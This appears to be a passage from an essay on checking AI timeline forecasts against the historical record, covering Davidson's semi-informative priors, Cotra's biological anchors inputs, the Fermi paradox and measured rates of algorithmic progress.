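A forecaster can almost always pass a tail test by widening the forecast. Suppose the median growth factor stays at 3, but the 90 percent interval widens to 0.3–30, and each draw keeps one rate for the decade. The share of draws at or above the record rises from 17 to 39 percent. But compute now shrinks over the decade in 22 percent of draws and grows more than a billionfold in another 24 percent, so nearly half of the draws fall outside the thresholds set earlier.

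Evans and Moshonov showed that, for a normal prior, the tail probability approaches 1 as the prior's standard deviation grows without limit. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns against widening a prior to avoid a conflict, because doing so biases the analysis.

A uniform prior for a success rate makes every number of successes in a fixed number of trials equally probable, so the tail probability is always 1, its highest possible value. But the tail probability also depends on the rule for stopping the trials. Evans and Moshonov also considered trials that continue until a set number of successes. If the tester planned to stop at the first success and it comes on the 100th trial, the tail probability under the same prior is only 0.01.

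Gabry and colleagues recommend that the simulations include some data sets that are extreme but plausible, and none that are completely implausible. This is a better standard than the tail test alone, which detects a range that misses the record. A forecaster also needs the thresholds, which detect a range that is too wide.

Box noted that the check becomes an ordinary significance test when the prior is concentrated very tightly around one success rate. That works because the trials are random. But if a forecasting model's equations are deterministic, a single growth rate produces only one history, so the tail probability is zero unless the record matches that history exactly or the forecaster adds a tolerance.

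Suppose the forecaster enters an annual growth factor of exactly 3, and the compute figures at the start and end of the record may each be wrong by a factor of 2. After one year, the gap between 3 and the recorded growth factor of 4.5 is only 0.4 standard deviations. After ten years, it is 4.1 standard deviations, and only a fixed growth factor between about 3.7 and 5.5 falls within two standard deviations of the record.

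| Yearly growth factor in the model | Draws at or above the record | Draws outside the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 6, one rate kept | 17% | 1.5% |
| 1.5 to 6, new rate every year | 0.1% | almost none |
| 0.3 to 30, one rate kept | 39% | 46% |
| exactly 3, with measurement error | 0.002% | almost none |

### When the combination is impossible

Training compute is the speed of the chips multiplied by how long they run. The total speed of the chips is the amount spent on them multiplied by the speed that each dollar buys, known as *price-performance*. The growth factors therefore obey an identity:

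$$\text{compute growth} = \text{spending growth} \times \text{price-performance growth} \times \text{run-length growth}$$

Spending here means the purchase price of the chips. Rental cost already depends on run length, so multiplying it by run length would count the time twice. The identity also assumes that companies always use the same fraction of their chips' theoretical speed. Epoch AI found that this fraction rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but it had data for only 22 models and left the trend out of its breakdown.

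That breakdown uses chip speed, number of chips and training time. Multiplying the three trends gives a growth factor of about 3.6 a year, compared with 4.2 for training compute measured directly. The two differ because some models lack data for one factor and some for another. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product was 4.3. Recorded trends can therefore deviate slightly from the identity without anyone having made a mistake, but the identity should hold exactly within a single simulated history.

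Independent sampling can break it badly. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four growth factors its own lognormal distribution:

| Yearly growth factor | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 | 1.25 to 3.2 |
| Price-performance | 1.25 | 1.04 to 1.5 |
| Run length | 1.2 | 0.96 to 1.5 |
| Compute | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |

If the program draws all four factors independently and holds them constant for ten years, each draw contains two figures for total compute growth, one drawn directly and one implied by the other three factors. The two figures differ by more than a factor of 10 in two-thirds of draws and by more than a factor of 1,000 in a fifth, even though the medians agree (2 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 3) and none of the intervals looks strange.

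The forecaster cannot see this fault in histograms of the individual inputs, and has to check that the two figures are equal in every draw. Drawing only three of the factors and calculating the fourth fixes the problem.

The three remaining factors may still depend on one another. If they are independent, the 90 percent interval for yearly compute growth is 1.7 to 5.2, and 11 percent of draws reach the recorded 4.5. If they always rise and fall together, the interval is 1.25 to 7.2, and 22 percent of draws reach 4.5. A forecaster who samples the factors independently by default is therefore making a substantial assumption about compute growth.

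Run length also has a practical limit. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, but sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. At that growth rate, run length would go from three months to more than seven years in a decade. In 70 percent of draws from the distribution in the table, it goes from three months to more than nine months over the same period. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to reach the limit around 2027, and notes that developers could respond by using more chips. Spending would then grow faster when run length stopped growing, but independent draws leave out this connection.

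Gabry and colleagues recommend looking through simulated data sets one at a time, like the pages of a flip book. In an AI forecast, each page would show compute, spending, price-performance and training run length from the same draw. Separate charts of each quantity's yearly median and range cannot show whether a single history contains both a seven-year training run and a new record-breaking model every year.

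## Arrival-date priors and the years without general AI

The simplest fact to check a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) against is that AGI has not arrived yet. A forecaster's inputs fail this prior predictive check if, when applied from the beginning of AI research, they make it very improbable that the field would reach the present without AGI. The check requires no data on compute or spending.

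### Each year as a trial

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) bases its forecast almost entirely on this record. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth launched the field, and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and that AGI had not arrived.

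In the simplest version, each calendar year is a *trial*, and every trial has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses a starting year, a definition of a trial, and a *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first trial succeeds. A fourth input, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate of p. Davidson mostly sets it to 1, which gives p a Beta(1, β) distribution with density β(1 − p)^(β−1). If β is 1, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A larger β puts more of the probability near p = 0. The first-trial probability is 1/(1 + β).

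For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over the prior gives

$$\Pr(\text{no success in } n \text{ trials}) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^n\, \beta(1-p)^{\beta-1}\, dp = \frac{\beta}{\beta+n}$$

The years 1956 to 2020 are 65 trials, none of which produced AGI. The uniform prior (β = 1), which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, gives this record a probability of 1/66, or 1.5 percent. It also implies a 50 percent chance of AGI in 1956 and a 91 percent chance within ten years. A first-trial probability of 1/100 (β = 99) gives the record a probability of 60 percent, and 1/300 (β = 299) gives it 82 percent.

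Laplace's prior therefore fails as a forecast of the waiting time, although a uniform prior always passes a test on the number of successes. But the 1.5 percent figure depends on counting each year as one trial. If a trial is a month, Laplace's prior gives the same 65 years a probability of 0.13 percent, and if it is two years, 3 percent. To remove this dependence, Davidson fixes the chance of success over some period and works back to the first-trial probability. Someone who thinks AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving in the first 20 years would then give 65 years without it a probability of about 73 percent, whether a trial is a month or a year.

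### What conditioning leaves behind

A forecaster can condition on the record by discarding the possibility that AGI arrived before 2021 and rescaling the remaining probabilities. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(β + n + m).

| First-trial probability | No AGI in 1956–2020 | AGI within 16 years, seen from 1956 | AGI in 2021–2036, given none before |
|---|---|---|---|
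| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 60% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Conditioning on the 65 failures lowers Laplace's forecast a lot, but it is still more than four times the forecast that starts from 1/300. Under Laplace's prior, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year. Davidson points out that there was another reason before the first trial began, which is that ambitious research projects usually take a long time, and conditioning on the failures doesn't add that knowledge to the forecast.

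A prior that fails the check this badly also gives an unstable forecast. Suppose the forecaster adds a 20 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures raise this chance to 23 percent, and the forecast for 2036 drops from 4.2 to 3.2 percent. With Laplace's prior, they raise it to 94 percent, and the forecast falls from 20 to 1.1 percent, which is lower than the sceptic's forecast in the last row of the table. Davidson considers such large updates a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

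Conditioning works much better across priors than within one. If a forecaster initially gives equal weight to Laplace's prior and to 1/300, Bayes' rule reduces the weight on Laplace's prior to under 2 percent, and the combined forecast is 4.5 percent. This correction is possible only if the forecaster included a better prior at the start.

The record also provides evidence only against high probabilities. A first-trial probability of one in a million makes 65 years without AGI almost certain, so it passes the check more easily than any prior in the table. To rule out such low values, Davidson turned to *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. Eleven ambitious goals achieved by scientific fields took a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak,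 and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. The forecast for 2036 varies sixfold over that range, and the check gives almost no help in choosing a value within it.

### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI is arguably a bigger attempt than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for US research, would get the same forecast as it would with calendar-year trials. If AI research grows at 11 percent a year, each year counts as about 2.5 years of growth at the average rate. In a third version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest training run to date.

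With a starting point of 1/300 for calendar years, the chance of no AGI by 2020 is 82 percent for calendar years, 65 percent for researcher-years, and about 61 percent for compute if five doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research. All three models pass the check comfortably, because none of them makes the absence of AGI surprising. Yet their forecasts for 2036 differ by up to a factor of three, at 4 percent for calendar years, 8 percent for researcher-years, and 7 to 13 percent for compute, depending on how much companies spend.

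Davidson's central forecast mixes the three kinds of trial with a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Also conditioning on no AGI by 2025 lowers this to 4.6 percent. Most of a drop like this comes from having fewer years left. For example, with calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percent, and it would still be 2.9 percent if the forecaster learned nothing from the five extra years without AGI.

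The forecast probability of AGI by a fixed date will keep falling in this way no matter how much AI systems improve, because the record doesn't include progress short of AGI. Davidson deliberately left this evidence out and offers the result as a starting point for readers to combine with whatever else they know.

### If the early years had almost no chance

Since every failure lowers the estimate of p, a model with a constant chance per trial makes AGI most probable in the first year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimated chance is 1 in 300 for 1956 and 1 in 365 for 2021. The estimate should be lower for 1956 than for 2021, because the computers of 1956 could not have run anything like a modern AI system.

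If the early years had almost no chance of success, their failures are weak evidence. The crudest way to allow for this is to start counting later. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, which leaves only 21 trials before 2021. Laplace's prior assigns a probability of 4.5 percent to this shorter run of failures, compared with 1.5 percent for the full run, and its forecast for 2036 rises from 20 to 42 percent. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast rises only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent, because the earlier failures had hardly changed so low a starting probability.

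Starting the count too early makes the forecast too low. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC and every year counts equally, the forecast is about 0.2 percent for any prior in the table. Davidson corrects for this by weighting years in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, so ancient years count for less. The seven millennia before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the 1/300 prior gives a forecast of around 3 percent.

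A better answer to the objection is a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown chance per year. Take two, and choose β so that the chance of having both within 100 years is 25 percent, the same as for a single achievement at 1/300:

$$\left(\frac{100}{\beta+100}\right)^2 = 0.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = 100$$

The chance of AGI in 1956 drops from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 10,000, as it should if the objection is right. But the chance of no AGI by 2020 rises from 82 to 84 percent, and the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2 to 5.3 percent. With 100 required achievements, the forecast is 6.9 percent. Accepting the objection thus raises the forecast, because the probability removed from the early years shifts to later in the century.

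That holds only if the forecaster keeps the 100-year total fixed and claims not to know how many achievements are still missing. In the example with two achievements, the 5.3 percent is an average over both possibilities. If one achievement is missing, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.8 percent, and if both are, it is 0.8 percent. So a forecaster who knows which is true learns far more from that than from 65 years without AGI. No version with a constant chance can represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive in a particular 20-year period but not before or after it.

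### Compute that someone has already used

The same check applies to a prior on how much training compute AGI needs. If the prior puts 20 percent of its probability below the compute used in the largest training run so far, it implies a 20 percent chance that a run of that size would already have been enough.

Cotra (2020) faced this problem in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The report estimates the compute needed to train *transformative AI* (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. TAI is AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3 to about 30 percent a year. The estimate combines six hypotheses, most of them based on a biological quantity. The *lifetime anchor* starts from the computation in a human brain between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra set the median for this hypothesis a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, with a standard deviation of about five orders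 of magnitude. The *evolution anchor*, at the high end, starts from the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations.

Between them are three hypotheses based on neural networks roughly the size of the brain. They differ in the *effective horizon*, which is how much experience the system needs before it can learn from the outcome. This ranges from seconds or minutes for the short horizon up to years for the long one. The three medians range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. The sixth hypothesis bases the number of adjustable values in the network on the size of the human genome.

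The largest training run of 2019 used about 10²³ operations to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra set the probability below that level to zero, removed a share that shrinks steadily on a logarithmic scale between 10²³ and 10²⁷, and left the probability above 10²⁷ unchanged. This removed about 30 percent of the probability under the lifetime anchor, 10 percent under the short-horizon hypothesis, and less than 5 percent under any other hypothesis.

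Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million. Cotra argues that this is too little computation for a transformative system, because companies that could afford far more would have trained one if it had been within reach. AlphaStar's failure to transform the economy is not in itself evidence for this, since nobody was trying to do that with StarCraft. The argument gets weaker as the cost of training rises, so it counts gradually less against larger amounts of computation.

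Cotra also saw that cutting off part of a distribution and rescaling the rest can hide the failure. In the plots, the lifetime anchor looks taller after losing its lower end. Cotra therefore counted the lost probability against the whole hypothesis, describing the evidence as almost a factor of 2, and gave the lifetime anchor a final weight of 5 percent. A loss of 30 percent justifies a factor of only 1.4, so most of the case against this anchor rested on other evidence, such as the observation that AI systems need many more examples than people do.

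Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, gives yearly growth factors of 3.6 for training compute and 10.7 for effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. After six years of growth at those rates, the largest training runs would use roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ with 2020 algorithms. The second figure is the one to compare with Cotra's distributions.

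It is far above the brain's 10²⁴ and several hundred times the lifetime anchor's median, so the central version of that anchor is ruled out. The anchor's upper end remains possible, because a normal curve with Cotra's median and spread still has about 30 percent of its probability above 4 × 10²⁹. The short-horizon median of 10³¹ is still more than ten times higher than the new level. Repeating Cotra's deletion from that level, with the same fade over four orders of magnitude, would leave only about a third of the probability density at 10³¹. It would not change the density at the long-horizon and evolution medians.

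Astral Codex Ten goes further and says the "seconds" anchor is ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. This conflates two meanings of "horizon". METR measures the length of task that a finished system can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience goes into each lesson during training. A system could learn from short lessons and still complete long tasks, as it would under the short-horizon hypothesis. The compute comparison is better evidence, and it weakens that hypothesis without ruling it out.

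### An empty sky

A non-event can also conflict with inputs that are too precise. The best-known case is the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. The usual way to estimate how many there should be is the Drake equation:

$$N = R_*\, f_p\, n_e\, f_l\, f_i\, f_c\, L$$

N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, is the product of the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. People usually enter one best guess for each factor.

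*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show the effect of replacing uncertain factors with point estimates. Nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it is empty would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if the nine factors are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty in 21.45 percent of simulations.

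Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations, but in the second, a few very crowded galaxies account for much of that average and the median is only about 9. Multiplying best guesses gives the right mean but doesn't show that many draws are far from it.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from the estimates that other scientists had published. In 30 percent of draws, N was below 1, and in 10 percent it was so low that humanity would be alone in the observable universe. When they used their own distributions instead, the figures were 52 and 38 percent, although the mean of N was still 27 million civilisations.

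The result depends on whether such wide uncertainty is justified. Nearly all of it comes from the origin of life, where Sandberg and colleagues use a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They argue that the waiting time for a chance chemical event can grow exponentially with the size of the molecules involved, so moderate uncertainty about the size produces vast uncertainty about the rate. They centred the distribution on one origin of life per habitable planet, which favours a crowded galaxy. Even with every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of an empty galaxy was 41 percent, so a critic would have to challenge the 50 orders of magnitude.

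They then conditioned on the fact that no other civilisation has been detected. This raised the 52 percent to between 53 percent, using only the lack of signals from 1,000 nearby stars, and 99.6 percent, assuming that a long-lived civilisation would have settled the galaxy by now. The median for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of about 2 at most. The lack of detections is therefore a reason to think that life rarely starts, but only very weak evidence that civilisations soon die out.

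## Growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency: the biological anchors report

The distribution of required compute is one of four inputs to Cotra's 2020 model. The other three are the rates at which spending grows, hardware improves and algorithms improve. Researchers had measured past rates for all three by 2020, so a prior predictive check could have compared Cotra's assumed rates with them before the report came out.

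### How the two models work

The model estimates when the largest affordable training run will be big enough to produce transformative AI. In a visual guide to the report, Epoch AI explains that it treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The probability that enough compute is available by year Y is

$$P(Y) = \sum_i w_i\, F_i\big(S(Y) \times H(Y) \times A_i(Y)\big)$$

S is the amount someone would spend on the largest training run, H is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. Their product is the effective compute available. For each biological hypothesis i, F is the probability that this much compute is enough, and w is the weight Cotra gives the hypothesis. Epoch AI later built an interactive model from the same four parts, with a different estimate of the compute required.

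*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) collects Cotra's inputs and the arguments for them. Spending on the largest run doubles about every six months until it reaches $1 billion in 2025. It then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest national economy, after which it grows with that economy at 3 percent a year. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis, because Cotra thought hypotheses that required less compute left less room for improvement. With these inputs, the probability is about 8 percent by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

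Davidson's 2023 successor to the biological anchors report, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also multiplies physical compute by software progress. But growth in both comes from a simulated economy, in which companies and researchers invest in chips, software and training runs. AI systems that can do part of the research on chips and software then speed it up. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. In between, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute.

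### Assumed and recorded growth

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten used the comparison to explain why Cotra's forecast was too late, and found the largest error in algorithmic progress. Cotra's and Davidson's models both assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI put the factor at 3.0.

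Astral Codex Ten also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Their inputs don't multiply to that figure, which is the same as the one it gives for recorded growth in training compute alone, so it is probably a slip. Cotra's inputs give two different rates, because spending growth slows sharply in 2025:

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, default | Epoch AI's data |
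|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 6.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 10.7 |

Between 2020 and 2025, Cotra's overestimate of growth in training compute partly offset an underestimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency. Over those five years, the assumed growth was about seven times too high for training compute and about 65 times too low for algorithmic efficiency. The forecast of effective compute was therefore too low by a factor of about nine, or roughly one year of growth at the recorded rate. By 2022, Cotra had noticed the overestimate of spending and, in an update to the report, judged a billion-dollar training run by 2025 less likely than before.

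Most of the delay in Cotra's forecast comes from the years after 2025, when Cotra assumes that growth drops to a factor of 2.4 a year. If growth continued at the recorded factor of 10.7, the gap between the actual trend and the forecast would widen by a factor of more than four every year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for a little over half of that gap, and slower growth in training compute accounts for the rest. We can't tell from the record up to 2025 whether Cotra was wrong to expect spending growth to slow after that.

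Crox also put the newer figures into Davidson's model. Raising the growth rates moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then lowered the effective compute that AGI requires from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, arguing that AI systems from 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. This moved the central case to late 2028. Astral Codex Ten credits the newer figures with moving the arrival of AGI to 2030, but the higher growth rates explain only about half of the shift in Crox's results.

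### The check that was possible in 2020

Cotra's main source on algorithms was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020). They measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and noted when each one first equalled AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They calculated its compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images it had processed up to that point. The best one from 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass.

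Cotra's input gives a much smaller gain over the same seven years. The compute required falls 11-fold if it halves every 2 years, 5-fold if it halves every 3 years, and 4-fold if it halves every 3.5 years.

The measurement is uncertain too. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training when it was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy. For every model except AlexNet, they also changed how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, declined during training. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4. I therefore treat a standard deviation of a factor of 2 as a reasonable tolerance. Cotra's fastest rate is then 2.0 standard deviations below the measurement, and the slowest is 3.5 below, so the input fails the check, though only narrowly at the fastest rate.

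A check on effective compute alone could have missed this. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while algorithms became 25 times more efficient. Together, these imply that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, or about 14-fold a year, twice the rate Cotra assumed for 2020 to 2025. But the 300,000-fold figure came from an early analysis in which compute doubled every 3.6 months, and Hadshar notes that a later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about 6 months. With that slower doubling, effective compute grew about 6.8-fold a year, almost exactly what Cotra assumed, so the total would have passed the check even though one of its parts failed.

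### Cotra's reasons for a slower rate

Cotra knew about the 44-fold gain and deliberately chose a slower rate. The measurement covered a narrow task with a clear benchmark, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody had yet trained a transformative system, so algorithms for training one could improve only indirectly, for example when a technique developed for image classifiers also helped with other tasks. Such a system might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment, and that algorithmic progress had received less attention than any other part of the model.

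These are sensible reasons to doubt that progress on ImageNet is typical, and some older evidence supported them. A 2013 review by Katja Grace covered six fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, summarised its results as halving times of 13 to 36 months, a range that includes much of Cotra's. Hernandez and Brown also warned that heavily funded problems may be the ones where progress is easiest, and that the same techniques might help little with some kinds of reasoning.

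However, Hernandez and Brown's other measurements pointed to faster progress. In machine translation, efficiency rose 61-fold in three years, doubling every 6 months. It rose 8-fold in about a year for Go and 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota 2, although each of those gains came from a single research group over a short period. For matching an image classifier more accurate than AlexNet, the doubling time was 17 months, close to the original 16. Every doubling time they reported for neural networks was 17 months or less, while the shortest Cotra used was 24 months. Translation was arguably the best guide to general AI, since Hernandez and Brown said language and games were attracting the most attention and investment.

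They also thought that 44-fold might be a large underestimate, because their method measures progress only after some system has reached the chosen performance. AlexNet did something that no earlier system could do, and the figure leaves out the compute that an older method would have needed to match it. They suggest, for example, that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing program, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

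The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection by informally backcasting Cotra's model. In a passage reproduced in *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky argues that the model implies a roughly 50-fold gain in efficiency since before deep learning. The old techniques with 50 times the compute should then match any AI achievement of 2021, which Yudkowsky plainly considers absurd. The gains that come with new capabilities matter to the forecast because it concerns a capability that no system has yet reached. This holds even if, as a defender could reply, the input describes ordinary improvement and excludes changes of paradigm.

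Cotra's reasons therefore justified extending the range to rates slower than the one measured on ImageNet, but not excluding every rate measured for neural networks.

### How far the check would have moved the forecast

Suppose that AI must cross twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, the rough distance that Astral Codex Ten uses. At a constant yearly growth factor g, this takes 12/log₁₀(g) years. The 16-month halving time corresponds to a factor of 1.7 a year, which can replace the 1.3 in the forecast:

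| Growth assumption | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to cross the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs after 2025 | 2.4 | 31 |
| The same, with algorithms at the rate measured by 2020 | 3.1 | 24 |
| Astral Codex Ten's figure for the old forecasts | 3.6 | 22 |
| The same, with algorithms at the rate measured by 2020 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Epoch AI's data | 10.7 | 12 |

The measured rate closes a little over a third of the gap in years, whichever of the two starting figures is right.

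Growth does not stay constant in Cotra's model, because spending eventually reaches its limit of 1 percent of the largest economy. A closer calculation keeps Cotra's path for spending and prices, counts algorithmic gains from 2020, and assumes an economy of $21 trillion in that year. The effective compute that Cotra's inputs reach in 2050 then arrives in about 2041 if algorithms improve at the rate measured by 2020, or in about 2034 if they improve 3-fold a year, and the 46 percent probability moves to the same dates. A ceiling on algorithmic gains, which this calculation leaves out, would make both shifts smaller.

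So the check would have identified the weakest input and moved the forecast by most of a decade. It would not have revealed the 3-fold rate, because most of the evidence for that came later. The translation results hinted at it but covered only three years.

Cotra's judgment of which inputs were weak was only partly reliable. Cotra considered the hardware forecasts the most likely to be knowably mistaken, but their growth rate has held up fairly well. Their starting level was less accurate. In 2022, Cotra noted that newer chips gave 2 to 3 times more compute per dollar than the one used in the report, that large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental price, and that they used about half of their chips' theoretical speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections raise compute per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13.5. That equals two to three years of growth at 2.4 times a year,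 and comparing growth rates would not reveal this error.

### Fixed values for uncertain inputs

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms were "modeled as static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution, but every draw from it used the same projections for prices and algorithms. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

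Fixing the halving time for algorithms at 2 years hides uncertainty about how much they will improve. If the halving time instead has a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 years and a 90 percent interval from 1 to 4 years, the 90 percent interval for improvement over three decades runs from a factor of about 180 to about a billion, nearly seven orders of magnitude.

This distribution passes the check for 2012 to 2019. Its 90 percent interval for the seven-year gain runs from 3.4-fold to 128-fold, and about 15 percent of draws reach 44-fold. But only about 1 draw in 300 has algorithms improving as fast as 3-fold a year, a rate researchers measured later. If the forecaster moved the median to the measured 16 months and kept the same relative spread, that share would rise to about 4 percent.

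Astral Codex Ten suggests that distributions would have allowed a formal *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much the forecast changes when each input changes, and that this analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. It probably would have, but Cotra had already discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers vary them. A sensitivity analysis also can't show that an input is wrong, because that requires comparing it with the record.

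### Inputs from a forecasting tournament

A second set of inputs for Cotra's model came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, answered each of three questions about quantities close to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar converted their median answers into growth rates. By their forecasts, compute prices would halve every 4.1 years, spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years, and the compute needed to match AlexNet would halve every 1.6 years. These inputs lower the model's probability that enough compute will be available by 2050 from 46 to 20 percent.

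The superforecasters' forecast of algorithmic progress was closer to the record than Cotra's, partly because their question was about ImageNet itself and needed no adjustment for general AI. Their spending forecast would have failed a check badly. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years, or grow 9 percent a year, while the largest training runs had recently been doubling about every 6 months. Many forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and some believed that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Their median forecast for the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and by 2023 Epoch AI estimated that a run had already cost more. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate at that point, so the record lay between the two forecasts.

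Hadshar found that most of the disagreement in results came from the differences over spending and prices, especially spending. Slowing the superforecasters' algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7, to imitate Cotra's adjustment, made little difference. The most important input therefore depends on the values of the others, and a forecaster who checks only the input that made Cotra's forecast fail could miss a larger error in another.

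### The latest measurements

Training compute has grown about 4-fold a year over the long run, with estimates from 3.6 to 5 depending on the method and period. The supply of chips appears to be growing more slowly. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The largest training run can grow faster than this only if it uses a larger share of the chips or lasts longer. If training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving 3-fold, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would take about 14 years instead of 12.

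Crox used Epoch AI's figures to set a range of 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold annual growth in hardware price-performance, and the lower value depends on exactly which years the trend covers. Cotra's 2.5-year halving time is equivalent to 1.32-fold annual growth, just below that range. Price-performance is becoming less informative because counting operations leaves out memory and communication between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

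The usual figure for algorithmic progress is still about 3-fold a year, and Epoch AI repeated it in its review of 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, or factors of 2.8, 4 and 3 a year. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because the first is Epoch AI's measurement of training compute, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is derived from the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

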